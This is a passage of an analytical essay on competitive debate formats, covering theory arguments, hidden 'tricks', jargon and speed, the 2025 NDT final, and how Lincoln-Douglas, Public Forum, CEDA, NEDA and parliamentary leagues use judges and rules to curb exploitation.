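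The author also tries to draw a firmer line by arguing that judges should punish only conduct that prevents them from evaluating the round impartially. Having better evidence would not count. Otherwise a debater could propose a rule against citing experts with PhDs because her own expert doesn't have one. This rules out some silly complaints, but the line is still hard to apply. In the author's example of conduct that crosses it, the negative adopts most of the affirmative's plan as his own, which makes her six-minute opening speech nearly useless. That looks more like a disadvantage to her than something that prevents the judge from being impartial.

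The first article compares theory to giving a student zero on a 100-question test because he saw part of one question in advance. This is a good argument against penalties that are too large for the offence. The article also says that fixing 1% of the unfairness in a round is pointless if a richer opponent has a 20% better chance of winning anyway. This is less convincing, because removing a small unfairness would be worthwhile if it had no downside. The better objection is that arguing about theory takes a minute that debaters could have spent on the resolution.

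### Trivial violations and hidden claims

Debaters have found many rules their opponents are likely to break. Clarke (2021), in *What are LOS and How to Beat Them*, criticises arguments that an opponent should have done something extra, such as defining a term or naming the part of government that would carry out a plan. As a high school debater in Texas, he had theory arguments like these ready for every negative speech. Some debaters prepare both "you must specify" and "you must not specify", and use whichever the opponent has violated.

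Clarke thinks the "you must" version is much harder to answer. A debater accused of doing something unfair can explain why she did it or offer to withdraw the argument, but one accused of leaving something out can say only that the omission did little harm. Under competing interpretations, even a little harm may be enough to lose the round. The accuser could often have fixed the problem by asking a question in cross-examination, but then he would have had no violation to allege.

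The accuser risks very little. Debaters sometimes ask the judge for a "reverse voting issue", or RVI, under which someone who makes a bad theory argument loses the round for it. Clarke says this is largely unavailable to debaters accused of an omission, because they have only defensive answers. A debater who makes a trivial theory argument therefore gives up only the time it takes. If the argument wins one round in twenty, it is worth making unless the negative could use the same minute to raise his chance of winning by more than five percentage points.

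In some rounds, debaters use what they call tricks, which are claims that decide the debate, hidden in a sentence they hope the opponent will miss. Debate Hotline lists several, with short answers to each. One is an instruction to evaluate the debate as it stands after a particular speech. If the affirmative includes this in her opening speech, names that speech as the cutoff, and the negative doesn't notice, a judge who treats the instruction as conceded has to ignore everything the negative says. In another tactic, a debater says that a certain number of dictionaries support her definition, but puts the definitions in footnotes to the document she shares instead of reading them aloud.

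Other tricks use puzzles from philosophy. In the Good Samaritan paradox, if someone ought to help an injured man, there must be an injured man to help. On some ways of formalising "ought", it seems to follow that the man ought to be injured. A negative debater could similarly claim that the resolution requires juveniles to commit violent felonies, since courts couldn't otherwise try them as adults. Debate Hotline answers that the affirmative is dealing with a problem that already exists and wishes it didn't. Another trick appeals to trivialism, the view that every statement is true. If so, the resolution is true and the affirmative wins. The negative can reply that the opposite of the resolution would also be true.

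These arguments work best on a judge who thinks her job is to decide whether the resolution is literally true, since one logical proof would then settle it. Debate Hotline advises students to ask the judge to compare the effects of adopting the resolution with the effects of not adopting it. A paradox about the word "ought" is irrelevant to that comparison. The advice is sensible, but following it means spending part of the speech arguing about what the judge should decide, which is itself a dispute about the rules.

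Philosophers have written seriously about these puzzles, but debaters use them mainly because an opponent may not know the answer or may not notice the question. This is a clear example of exploitation, because a judge can vote on a puzzle without learning anything about juveniles.

### Why insiders use so much jargon

Jargon lets debaters fit more theory into a speech. In Debate Hotline's prepared arguments, "No RVIs" means "If I lose this argument, I shouldn't lose the round for having made it". "DTD", or "drop the debater", means the judge should give the opponent a loss instead of just ignoring the unfair argument. "Use C/I" means the judge should apply competing interpretations. All three arguments, with a reason for each, take 35 words, or six seconds at 350 words a minute.

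Experts in most fields use abbreviations, and a judge who knows these will understand a debater who says "DTD". But she may also fill in an argument the debater hasn't made. The file's case for competing interpretations, for example, includes the unsupported claim that it "sets the best norms". A judge who has heard the full argument many times may supply the missing reasons from memory. Piotrowski's complaint about judges who complete arguments applies here too.

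Other people can't follow these debates at all. Paulsen says that when the debaters at that first tournament asked whether he had a paradigm, he told them he didn't have a pair of dimes but did have a quarter. He was a former debater and had argued about burdens of proof before his state's highest court, so he probably had more relevant training than most parents who volunteer to judge. Students have the same difficulty. Debate Hotline calls tricks the most complicated type of debate and describes its file on them as a simple introduction, but a novice would need someone to explain much of it.

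In one respect, jargon is worse than speed for an outsider checking a judge's decision. He can slow down a recording of a fast speech, but that won't tell him what an RVI is. According to a summary quoted by Alston and Timmons, the critic Douglas Ehninger worried that specialised terminology and a narrow focus on how to play the game would make debate "increasingly esoteric and irrelevant".

### Enforcement as a way to win

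The main defence of theory is that no rulebook can foresee everything debaters will invent. For example, Debate Hotline's answer to tricks includes a theory argument that debaters must leave their opponents some way to win. A league probably wouldn't think to write such a rule until a debater had left an opponent with no way to win. With theory, the first debater to face a new tactic can object immediately and ask the judge to remove its advantage.

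Disclosure is the best example of theory arguments supporting a useful norm. By 2021, according to DebateDrills, debaters on the national circuit generally agreed with disclosure and mostly complied. That doesn't prove that theory caused the change, since teams like Wake Forest's had been publishing their evidence voluntarily. But the prospect of losing a round must have persuaded some reluctant debaters. Clarke dislikes most "you must" rules, but he thinks there are very compelling arguments for giving a loss to debaters who don't disclose.

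He also says that theory ultimately aims to reduce its own use. If theory only deterred abuse, it should become rarer as debaters learned to behave. But debaters also gain from finding violations by their opponents, so when everyone complies with the existing rules, they have a reason to invent new ones. They also have no reason to help their opponents comply beforehand.

Reliable figures on how often theory decides rounds are hard to find. Clarke recalls that theory debates were "more the norm than the exception" in Texas around 2016–17, but this is one former debater's memory of one state. Debaters do prepare many theory arguments in advance. *Comprehensive Theory File* (Anish T, 2022) includes arguments that fairness matters more than education and that education matters more than fairness, and it covers both sides of whether a judge should favour the affirmative or the negative on theory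 when in doubt. Debaters normally prepare both sides of a resolution, but if a debater will argue for either rule depending on which one his opponent broke, his complaint is weak evidence that anyone was treated unfairly.

Written rules help, though debaters can use them in the same way. The National Speech & Debate Association requires debaters to say the author's surname and the year aloud when they introduce evidence. Debate Hotline turns this rule into a theory argument that opponents who hide definitions in footnotes should lose. The debaters can't then dispute what the rule is, but they can still argue about whether a missing surname should decide a debate about criminal justice.

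Some judges try to discourage weak theory. One who competed in three formats says in *Judge Philosophies* that they usually won't vote on a procedural argument unless the debater has explained the reasons for it and the harm done, but they make an exception for arguments that are "completely dropped". This exception removes much of the protection, because debaters hide claims so that their opponents will drop them. Other judges refuse to hear theory at all, but debaters can argue with that rule too, and it would be hard to design a paradigm they couldn't argue with. A debater writing for Ethos Debate describes hearing this refusal from a judge just before a round and planning to persuade the judge that nobody can separate theory from debate, then make the arguments anyway.

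### The 2025 national final

The final of the 2025 National Debate Tournament is a harder case than a missing surname. The University of Kansas, the top seed, proposed a carbon tax of at least $190, doubling every year, on emissions from private jets, frequent business flyers, superyachts and extra homes. Kansas argued that taxing the luxuries of the richest Americans would prevent catastrophic climate change.

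Binghamton University, on the negative, rejected the way Kansas debated. According to the National Debate Tournament's *2025 NDT Alumni News* (2025), Binghamton argued that a model of debate built on empirical evidence and policy analysis didn't teach skills students could use elsewhere, treated minorities as lives to be saved, and ignored the history of Black people's marginalisation in debate and society. It asked the judges to vote negative as a luxury tax on the Kansas debate programme, and won by three votes to two.

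This departure from the usual style of debate had precedents. The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Book 2020* (2020) says that college debate in the 2010s sometimes felt like "two parallel activities", one concerned with traditional policy questions and the other with identity, political engagement and challenges to policy debate itself. It calls the 2013 and 2017 champions, Emporia State and Rutgers-Newark, "non-policy" competitors. Ryan Wash, one of the two Emporia State debaters who won in 2013, coached Binghamton in 2025.

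Binghamton's supporters can argue that its arguments were a legitimate answer to what Kansas did in the round. Joe Schatz, the team's director, says in Binghamton University's *From underdogs to national champions* (2025) that when his debaters ask opponents why their research matters, a generic answer shows that the opponents haven't thought about what their education is for. Kansas could have defended the value of policy research, and its debaters had plenty of experience doing it. The challenge also wasn't hidden in a sentence they happened to miss. Eli Turner-Louis, one of the winners, describes much of her strategy as personal narrative instead of traditional evidence. Her experience of debate is relevant if the judges are deciding whether debate treats people like her fairly.

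The argument about a luxury tax on Kansas is harder to defend as a way to help a judge decide whether the carbon tax is a good idea. If Kansas had argued against the carbon tax, it would have had just as much money and prestige, so Binghamton could have asked for the same penalty. An argument that works equally well against either answer can't show which answer is better. The complaint that Kansas treated minorities as lives to be saved is easier to defend, because it concerns the reasons Kansas gave. Even so, the judges could have supported the carbon tax for other reasons, as *Judge Choice* suggests.

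By this standard, the luxury-tax argument was exploitation if the judges' job was to find the better case on carbon taxes. But Binghamton openly disputed that this was the judges' job, and the tournament's loose rules for picking a winner left the judges free to agree. This is different from slipping a trick past an opponent or confusing a judge with jargon, because the judges could understand exactly what Binghamton was asking and still say no, as two of them did.

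The tournament's account gives no reasons for the five votes, so it does not show whether the majority accepted the luxury tax, preferred Binghamton's idea of education, or thought Kansas answered badly. *KU Debate Team is national runner-up at National Debate Tournament* (Barcomb-Peterson, 2025) reports that the teams had also met in the preliminary rounds, when Kansas won 2–1. Each team therefore received four of the eight votes across the two rounds, and the result is very little help in deciding whether to tax private jets.

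## Formats made for judges without debate training

Leagues can make speed and jargon less useful by choosing judges without debate training. A parent who has never judged before will catch only fragments of a speech at 350 words a minute and won't know that "DTD" means "drop the debater." She also hasn't learned to treat an unanswered argument as conceded, so a team gains little by making more arguments than its opponents can answer. If she votes for the debaters she understood and found convincing, both teams have a reason to slow down and use ordinary words.

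Policy debaters already slow down when they have to, according to *Assisted Rhetorical Suicide* by Habig, a coach in Ohio. He thought the teams who speed-read in the final of the Glenbrooks, a large invitational tournament, were probably also doing well at the national championship by arguing at "the pace of a small town lawyer". He says students adapt to whoever is judging because they want to win.

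Using judges without debate training discourages speed and jargon only if those judges mark down speakers they can't follow. If a judge instead assumes that anyone so fast and technical must be good at debate, speed and jargon still help the speaker.

A league also has to decide whether to use lay judges, who have no training in competitive debate, or trained judges who decide as an ordinary informed person would. A trained judge can follow arguments that a lay judge would miss, so she has to keep herself from voting for them. American high school leagues have relied more on lay judges, and international university debating has relied more on trained ones.

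### Lincoln-Douglas

In 1979, an executive from Phillips Petroleum, the main sponsor of what is now the National Speech & Debate Association, watched a debate at the league's national championship and found it incomprehensible, according to McCordick (2017), a former high school debater writing in the magazine *America*. The executive complained to the league's executive council, which McCordick says created Lincoln-Douglas debate in response. *In which we honor Ted Turner Debate* (2026), a post on a debate coach's blog, gives almost the same account but treats it as a story people tell, and puts the visit at around 1980. Copeland (2002), who became the league's secretary in 1986, writes in *About Controversy* that the league adopted the format in 1980.

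The format takes its name from the debates over slavery between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. One debater argues against another, and the resolution asks for a value judgement. McCordick's examples include whether it is morally permissible to kill one innocent person to save several others, and whether idealism matters more than pragmatism when they conflict. Students can prepare for these questions without a year of research, and a judge can think about them without knowing policy details. The founders hoped that debaters would have less reason to hurry if they had less evidence to read out.

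The speech times also put less pressure on the affirmative than those in policy debate. Under the current rules in the National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026), the negative speaks for seven minutes and the affirmative then has four to reply. If each argument takes 30 seconds and each answer 20, as in the earlier illustration, the negative makes 14 arguments and the affirmative answers 12. She drops two, compared with 11 in policy debate. To answer everything, she would have to speak about 17% faster than he does, compared with 73% in policy debate. But he can still gain by speaking faster, and only the judge can prevent that. If he doubles his speed and she doesn't, she drops 16 of his 28 arguments.

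For some years judges apparently discouraged fast speaking. McCrady, a coach in Maryland, recalls in *Speed in L/D* that people frowned on speed in the early days and encouraged a natural delivery. By 2000 he was describing a round at his district tournament in which the negative presented her case at over 200 words a minute, while her opponent spoke at a little over half that rate. The opponent tried hard to answer every argument but lost. McCrady was estimating by ear, and 200 words a minute is a conversational speed. The difference between the two debaters matters more than the figure, because it is nearly as large as in the example where the affirmative drops 16 arguments.

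He also noticed that fast debaters were presenting five or six main arguments instead of the usual three. Some of the judges who accepted this could follow, he writes, while others couldn't but refused to penalise the speaker, and even gave her credit for putting her opponent at a disadvantage. The second group is a serious problem for a format that relies on judges to discourage speed. These judges had presumably learned that good debaters talk fast, so they took their own confusion as a sign of the speaker's skill. McCrady contrasts this with his jury service in 1995. Those jurors had not been taught to admire a lawyer they couldn't understand, and the prosecutor spoke slowly enough that none of them missed his point.

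Lincoln-Douglas had trouble keeping judges like those jurors. Many of its first judges came from policy debate and were used to speed, and the league's original guidelines were too general to stop them from applying the same standards. Later, former competitors came back to judge. Henson (2002), in *The Controversy*, regards this as an advantage of Lincoln-Douglas and policy debate, because each produces graduates qualified to judge it. But someone who won rounds by speaking fast can follow fast speech and probably considers it a skill worth rewarding. Habig describes a related process in Ohio policy debate. People who dislike speed stay away, so most of those left are veterans who tolerate it. Newcomers then conclude that they need speed to win, and the format can become faster without anyone changing its rules.

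The arguments also changed. Henson wrote in 2002 that kritiks were gaining popularity in Lincoln-Douglas, and McCordick says that some debaters eventually refused to discuss the resolution. Debaters now make theory arguments and propose plans, even though the resolution is supposed to be about values. Ethan Elasky, who now works on AI debate, ranked highly in Lincoln-Douglas and used college policy rounds for practice. In his comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, he says that both formats have "degenerated to argumentative games", with almost no rules beyond two opposing sides, the speech times and a resolution that debaters often ignore. He makes this criticism even though he found this style more fun than debating for lay judges.

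Most of these accounts concern the national circuit, the tournaments that teams travel across the country to attend. Local rounds vary widely. But the format's founders wanted the public to be able to follow debates at the national championship too, and the most competitive debaters have moved furthest from that goal.

### Public Forum

In November 2002 the league tried again, and Roberts (2002), in *NFL's New Debate Division*, announced a one-year trial of an event provisionally named Controversy. By January it had become Ted Turner Debate, after the CNN founder who supported it, and it later became Public Forum. Roberts complained that policy and Lincoln-Douglas debaters used code words that ordinary people didn't understand and often talked "beyond the speed limit".

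He also said openly that the league needed money and members. Only about 600 of its roughly 1,700 schools took part in policy debate, and that number was falling fast. He wanted an event that small schools could afford and that television networks would broadcast, as they did the national spelling bee. Helping judges find the better case was therefore only one of several aims, and an entertaining debate may not be the best way to help them.

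According to the 2026 blog post, the league loosely based the event on *Crossfire*, a CNN programme in which guests argued about the news. Two teams of two debate a current question. One of Roberts's sample topics was that airline pilots should be armed in the cockpit. Between speeches they hold a "crossfire", in which debaters from both sides may ask and answer questions freely. Before each round, the team that wins a coin toss chooses either its side or its place in the speaking order, and the other team makes the remaining choice. The table compares the rules Roberts announced with the association's current ones. The last entry, on who judges now, comes from the blog post.

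| | Launch rules, 2002 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| First and second speeches | 4 minutes each | 4 minutes each |
| Crossfire after each pair of speeches | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Summary speech | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Grand crossfire, with all four debaters | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Final speech | 1 minute, on one issue only | 2 minutes |
| Preparation time for each team | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
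| Whole round, with preparation | 33 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Topic | New every month | New every month or two |
| Judges | Members of the community, with most debate veterans excluded | Anyone, often mainly parents |

The equal speeches remove much of the time pressure. Durkee (2003) points out in *Ted Turner Debate* that neither side gets the long stretch of speaking time that the negative has in the two older formats. At the same speeds as before, an opening case contains eight arguments, and the opposing team's next speaker has time for 12 answers. She would run out of time only if her opponents talked more than 50% faster than she does. The second team has a harder job if it saves all its answers for its second speech, because by then it has heard eight minutes of argument.

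The one-issue rule for the final speech, which Roberts called the "last shot", was stricter. A debater who argued a second issue lost the round. This prevented debaters from finishing with a list of everything the other side had failed to answer. The association's current rules for the event don't include the one-issue rule.

The restriction on judges caused the most argument. Roberts wanted librarians, business people and others who might sit on a jury. He excluded college debaters, former debaters and any coach who wasn't also a classroom teacher. Henson, who fell into all three groups, objected that the league was disqualifying everyone who knew how to judge, and that students would get no useful feedback. Even people who had competed in the new event would be unable to judge it afterwards. Copeland replied that the league was keeping experienced debaters out for the same reason courts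 keep lawyers off juries, and that this would stop the event "from turning into Policy Debate".

They were partly describing the same effect. When a college debater tells a student after a round that she lost because she left an argument unanswered, the student learns something about debating, but she also learns to collect arguments that her opponents leave unanswered. The league couldn't easily keep the first lesson and avoid the second. But it excluded people based on their debating history, which is a crude measure of what they can follow. John Bredehoft, who commented on McCordick's article, debated from 1972 to 1980 and enjoyed speaking fast, yet decades later he would have made a fairly good lay judge. He was "largely lost at sea" when he watched a leading high school tournament.

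Critics also attacked the event's design. In *Debating About Debating*, Durkee compares an essay by Kate Shuster with Copeland's reply, both from the league's magazine in April 2004. Shuster thought the league's bans on plans and kritiks were artificial, because someone who argues for arming pilots has at least a rough plan in mind, and an opponent may well want to question an assumption behind it. She also thought students were playing safe with ready-made speeches that didn't answer each other, because there were no settled standards. Durkee agreed that crossfire exchanges often raised objections that nobody developed until very late in the round.

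Shuster's other main complaint was that open crossfire put women and students less fluent in English at a disadvantage. Copeland dismissed this as "out of date, if not sexist" and gave the example of extemporaneous speaking, where students give short speeches on current events. Durkee replied that nobody in that contest has to interrupt to be heard. Neither side seems to have had data, but Shuster and Durkee's explanation is plausible. If debaters who interrupt get more of the three minutes, the judge hears more of their arguments, regardless of their quality. The association now tells teams to take turns asking questions in the grand crossfire so that neither dominates.

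Shuster wanted to replace the event with parliamentary debate, in which teams learn the topic about 15 minutes before the debate. Copeland said parliamentary debate would reward glibness. Durkee thought both formats rewarded glibness, and proposed a regional version of policy debate with community judges and arguments limited to the merits of the plan.

Fifteen years after Public Forum's launch, McCordick called it by far the easiest format to understand, but said that its speed had increased "markedly", along with the amount of evidence. By 2026, according to the blog post, leagues no longer barred anyone from judging. A team might be judged by an expert college debater in one round and by a parent who had never judged before in the next. The post's author likes this because teams have to adjust to both.

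The style of a Public Forum round therefore depends a lot on the judge. A team that expects the judge to complete its arguments, like the one Piotrowski heard talking about artillery, would probably do badly in front of a parent. But debaters may not need to speak very slowly for parents. Rick Brundage, another commenter on McCordick's article, has seen interested parents easily follow debates at around 200 words a minute.

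It is harder to say how common theory arguments and kritiks are. The league originally banned kritiks from the event. The current rules still forbid formal plans and counterplans (rival plans from the negative), but they don't mention kritiks, theory or speed. The blog post says most complaints about evidence now concern debaters who paraphrase their sources or make "bogus strategic challenges". These challenges sound much like trivial theory arguments.

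Copeland's prediction has proved fairly accurate. The league let experienced debaters judge, and the event came to look more like the older formats. But McCordick also mentions dozens of new summer camps and companies that sell ready-made evidence in the same period, and either could have sped up debates in front of any judge. Lincoln-Douglas is a more informative comparison. It was about 20 years old when McCrady complained about speed at a district tournament. Public Forum is now older than that, and according to the blog post, any reasonably intelligent adult can still judge it. This is probably largely because its debaters regularly face parents as judges.

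### What untrained judges reward

When Roberts announced the event, he warned that a speaker could "win all of the issues in a round but lose the debate" through indifference to communication. This lets a lay judge vote against a debater for talking too fast, and also lets her reject the better case because the debater presenting it was dull.

Durkee's 2003 article gives a lot of advice on winning over such a judge. He had coached for 29 years, but the event was only months old, so he was mostly predicting what would work. He thought the judge would ask herself which debater she trusted more, and that the impression a debater made would matter more than which arguments each side had answered. He recommended personal stories, statistics and a lot of repetition. In crossfire, he expected judges to prefer the debater who stayed calm while the others shouted.

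Some of this would help a judge see the better case. A story can make an abstract point about airline security easier to follow, and repeating an argument helps someone who isn't taking notes. Composure doesn't help in this way, because a debater can be just as calm when he is wrong.

One piece of Durkee's advice exploits the lack of a flow more directly. He tells the second speaker to pick out the other side's "most attackable issues" and reply to one or two of them instead of answering the case line by line. Suppose the team in favour of arming pilots makes a strong argument that a gun is the last defence once hijackers reach the cockpit, and a weak one that passengers would feel safer. If the opponents refute the weak argument with a memorable example and never mention the strong one, a judge without notes may remember only that the opponents won the exchange. A judge with a flow would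 see that the strong argument went unanswered. Lay judges therefore make trivial arguments less useful, but they also make it easier for debaters to ignore serious ones without losing.

Untrained judges also struggle to check facts. If a debater says confidently that most airline pilots learned to shoot in the armed forces, the opponents may have no figure of their own, and "we doubt that" sounds weaker than a statistic. Short-lived topics make this worse because teams have less time to discover which claims are false. Paraphrasing adds to the problem because the judge hears only the debater's summary of what an expert wrote. Trained judges don't know the figure either, but they are more likely to notice that nobody gave a source.

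Durkee expected coaches to study judges. He suggests finding out a judge's occupation, political affiliation or civic organisation before the round, and polling citizens on the topic. During the round, debaters could watch the judge's face to see which arguments were working. If the judge is a nurse, an example from nursing may help her understand a point. But a team that learns her politics and leads with what her party already believes is exploiting belief bias. Circuit judges have political beliefs too, but they often publish a paradigm explaining how they try to set them aside. Lay judges sit in silence, as Durkee notes with some relief, so debaters have to guess what they think.

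He did suggest a ballot that would make this problem easier to see. Before the debate, each judge circles whether she tends to agree or disagree with the topic. If these opinions made no difference, judges who agreed would vote for the pro side about as often as judges who disagreed. A league could check this after a few hundred rounds. But people who have just written down an opinion may be more reluctant to change it.

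Lay judges also need help with the rules. Durkee worried that a team could break them by speaking at high speed or offering a counterplan, and still win because the judge didn't recognise the violation. He advised tournaments to decide in advance how to settle such disputes. This arrangement brings experienced people back into the decision and gives teams a reason to lodge protests.

Some judges accidentally voted for the wrong team. The side opposing the topic can speak first in Public Forum, which confused them. Durkee counted ballots at nine tournaments and found at least one at each that left serious doubt about which team the judge had meant to choose. At three of the tournaments, teams whose ballots had qualified them for the elimination rounds didn't advance, because a judge then explained that the other team should have won. An experienced judge made the same mistake at a national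 qualifying tournament, so inexperience wasn't the only cause. Clearer ballots can prevent these mistakes, but they can't stop judges from wrongly trusting a debater who sounds calm.

Researchers don't seem to have had lay and trained judges decide the same rounds, so nobody knows which group picks the better case more often. Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories comes closest, and most of its participants were presumably untrained. It had no comparison group of debate judges, though, so it can't show whether training would have protected the participants. Training might even have made some rhetorical devices more effective. A former debater may discount a confident manner but still be impressed by a long list of arguments.

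### Trained judges who imagine an ordinary listener

A league could try to combine a trained judge's note-taking with a lay judge's intolerance of jargon. The World Universities Debating Championship asks its judges to decide roughly as an ordinary, intelligent voter would. These judges can still record every argument and recognise a broken rule, but they are supposed to give no credit for technical terms the voter wouldn't understand or points made too fast for the voter to follow.

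In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, David Africa, who now works on AI debate, says that parliamentary debaters still misuse buzzwords such as "structural reasons", or speak very quickly, because judges reward it. Africa competed in British, Asian and Australasian parliamentary formats, won what he describes as the biggest debate tournament in the world, and chaired its open final as a judge a year later.

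The phrase "structural reasons" is useful when it introduces a cause built into a system. A debater might say that insurers have a structural reason to reject claims, because they keep the money they don't pay out. If he says only that insurers behave badly for structural reasons, he has explained nothing. An ordinary voter would probably wait for the explanation, but a trained judge, who has heard the phrase introduce many good arguments, may write down that the debater gave an explanation.

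Africa comments only briefly and doesn't say how often this happens or how fast people speak. Parliamentary debaters may still be much easier to follow than policy debaters. But his account fits the main difficulty with imagining a listener: people are bad at knowing what someone else would fail to understand. A judge who has spent years at tournaments may believe that any intelligent voter could follow a speech when most could not, and there is no such voter in the room to correct her.

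The judge also has to decide which of the voter's traits to imitate. Real voters trust confident speakers and seldom check statistics. She should presumably adopt the voter's vocabulary and listening speed without becoming as easy to charm, but "decide as a voter would" doesn't specify which traits to leave out. Two conscientious judges could choose differently, and debaters would learn to use whatever appeals work on both.

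Tournaments could test whether their judges imagine the ordinary voter accurately. They could play recordings of winning speeches to people who have never debated and ask them to repeat the main argument. If most couldn't, the judge had credited the speaker with an argument that an ordinary voter would have missed.

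## Formats that restrict the topic or the evidence

In 1971, Jack Howe and five other college coaches founded what became the Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA). They tried to slow debate down by changing what students argued about instead of who judged them. Monroe, who was an undergraduate debater at Carroll College in Montana, writes in his thesis *A Call For Criteria* (dated 1992) that they were reacting against policy debate at the National Debate Tournament. Newcomers there had to cope with fast delivery, a specialised vocabulary and so much research that debaters "basically needed to live in the library".

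A policy topic that lasts all year gives teams time to collect thousands of cards (excerpts of quoted evidence), so they always have more to read out. If the topic changed sooner or needed less evidence, debaters might run out of material before their speaking time ended. American parliamentary debate later removed cards altogether.

### CEDA's value topics

Howe set out CEDA's aims in a 1981 essay that Monroe summarises. A good CEDA debater would have hundreds of pieces of evidence, not the thousands policy debaters needed, and would support some points with reasoning alone. If she didn't have time for all her points, she should make fewer. Howe also wanted introductions, conclusions and some humour, because he thought debaters had begun to treat the judge as a machine for analysing evidence.

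He even asked judges to be forgiving when a debater left an argument unanswered for lack of time. This would have weakened the concession rule, which makes spreading effective. But a judge can't tell from a blank on the flow whether the debater ran out of time or had no answer. A debater who expects to be forgiven can therefore leave the hardest objection until last and run out of time.

CEDA used two topics a year and chose statements of value, such as that one thing is more important than another. It attracted schools that wanted an alternative, and the number competing grew from 18 in 1971 to 300 by 1985.

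CEDA's slower delivery didn't last. Monroe says CEDA debaters had been speeding up since the association began, and that it could be hard to tell CEDA debate from National Debate Tournament (NDT) debate by how people spoke. He cites a 1991 study for CEDA's yearbook in which K. R. Colbert compared the speaking rates of finalists in both. Monroe reports the study's average of 284 words a minute for NDT finals but gives no figure for CEDA, so his claim that they sounded alike seems to rest on his own experience.

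### Arguing about the standard

Value topics also left judges without an agreed test. In policy debate, the affirmative proposes a plan, and debaters broadly agree that the plan has to address a serious problem, work, and do more good than harm. The CEDA topic for spring 1993 was that the UN's implementation of its human rights declaration was "more important" than protecting state sovereignty. To decide that, a judge needs a standard for "more important". CEDA debaters called this standard the criteria and often argued about it during the round.

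Suppose the affirmative proposes to count the people saved from torture, and the negative proposes to count the wars avoided. Each team can do well by its own standard without answering the other. The judge has to choose between the standards, and Monroe complains that a team must either know the judge's personal values beforehand or get lucky. A team that knows the judge fears war more than tyranny can exploit her belief bias by choosing a standard that counts wars.

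Monroe wanted judges to use only the affirmative's standard, and to vote negative immediately if the negative showed that the standard was flawed. He thought this would make affirmative teams choose fair standards, since they would lose the round with an unfair one. That seems right, but the negative would also gain from finding fault with any standard, however fair. It could win without mentioning human rights, much as a debater can win on a theory argument about disclosure.

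Most teams in spring 1993 avoided the question of values. They argued that the word "implementation" in the topic called for a policy, and presented plans for one or two countries. Their opponents replied that the plans would lead to nuclear war, environmental collapse or epidemics of diseases like Ebola. On the previous topic, whether the welfare system made life worse for the urban poor, some teams had argued that food stamps would destroy the world's ecosystem.

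Debaters found many of these arguments in their back files, the crates of evidence they had kept from earlier topics. CEDA's short topics limited how long debaters could research each one, but this may have made back files more valuable. Research on food stamps is useful for one semester, while evidence that economic growth will ruin the environment can be reused on later topics, against almost anything that helps the economy. A student with little time for research could use the more general evidence in more rounds.

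CEDA eventually gave up the restriction. Its members kept a topic about Mexico for the whole of 1995–96, and from 1996–97 the association used a year-long policy topic. CEDA now prepares that topic with the National Debate Tournament's committee and the American Debate Association. Two of the champions mentioned earlier, Emporia State in 2013 and Rutgers-Newark in 2017, were the first teams to win both the National Debate Tournament and CEDA's championship.

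The association's description of itself took longer to change. More than 25 years after its founding, its executive secretary, Simerly, still wrote in *"Speak a new world!" The Cross Examination Debate Association* that it stressed a balance between analysis, evidence and delivery. Its website now calls CEDA the primary national association for college policy debate, with over 200 teams at its championship. The league is successful, but it no longer offers an alternative to policy debate. Howe had founded CEDA partly to open college debate to outsiders, but Corbit (2017), in a dissertation on judging at CEDA's 2014 championship, notes that many scholars had come to see college debate as closed to them.

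### A smaller league with stricter rules

Some educators wanted to restore CEDA's original aims. Gary Horn, who coached at Ferris State University in Michigan, co-founded the National Educational Debate Association (NEDA) in 1994 (Young and Cram Helwich, *Reimagining the Future of Intercollegiate Debate*, 2023). The founders saw tournaments as an extension of the speech classroom, where students should win by debating in ways that would persuade a court, a legislature or a public meeting. NEDA refers its members to Howe's 1981 essay for a fuller description of the atmosphere the founders wanted.

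NEDA restricts topics less than CEDA once did. Its debaters argue a value topic in the autumn and a policy topic in the spring, and it encourages published evidence as long as debaters name the source, its qualifications and the date. It relies more on its judges. According to Underberg's *The National Educational Debate Association*, tournament hosts should try to give half of all ballots to lay judges, such as business people, politicians and lawyers.

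NEDA's rules, last revised in 2004, also give judges powers that they lack in most leagues. A judge can give both teams a loss if neither debates acceptably. A judge should also stop the round and vote at once against a team that speaks incomprehensibly, behaves abusively or sidesteps the central issues. The rules warn debaters that people often dismiss counterintuitive claims however much evidence supports them. A team that claimed water use by data centres would cause human extinction could therefore expect to lose that argument even if nobody answered it. But a team could also lose an argument that is true but sounds wrong, such as that a new road can make traffic worse.

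The procedure for topicality is more precise. The negative may raise it only in its first speech, and the affirmative must answer in its next one. The judge rules aloud after the cross-examination that follows the second negative constructive. If she agrees with the negative, the debate ends. Otherwise, nobody may mention topicality again, and she can't vote on it later.

NEDA's procedure stops a common tactic, in which the negative raises topicality, sees whether the affirmative answers it badly, and if so spends a whole rebuttal on it. Under the procedure, the negative has to find out early whether the argument worked. A weak topicality argument still uses up some of the affirmative's speaking time, though. Under the rules, judges should deduct speaker points when the negative raises topicality only to use up time, but speaker points don't decide who wins, so a team may accept the deduction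 to improve its chances of winning.

NEDA also controls who takes part. Its tournaments are for members only, and a new member needs a sponsor and a two-thirds vote of the executive council. If most members agree that the association has abandoned its original ideals, they are supposed to dissolve it and stop using its name. The founders evidently had in mind what happened to CEDA. But members who had themselves abandoned those ideals would also vote on whether to dissolve the association.

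NEDA has stayed small. Underberg counted ten tournaments a year, and it has since held about eight, mostly in the Midwest, compared with more than 60 for CEDA. This makes it hard to tell how well its rules would work elsewhere. People who join a league like this probably want slow debate already, so they have less need of a judge to slow them down.

### Debate without cards

American parliamentary debate uses the other restriction and doesn't let debaters read out evidence at all. According to Trapp's *Parliamentary debate as public debate*, debaters in the National Parliamentary Debate Association learn the topic about 15 minutes before the round and can't use published materials during it. They have to rely on what they already know. UC San Diego's *NPDA (team Parliamentary Debate)* says debaters get 20 minutes to prepare, and that between 200 and 250 schools attend at least one of the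 association's tournaments in a year. The older American Parliamentary Debate Association, long popular with Ivy League universities, had a similar format. Monroe says its debaters couldn't cite sources in their speeches.

A team can't collect thousands of cards on a topic it has known for 15 minutes. This removes much of the advantage of a large squad with paid researchers and lets a student with no budget compete by reading the news.

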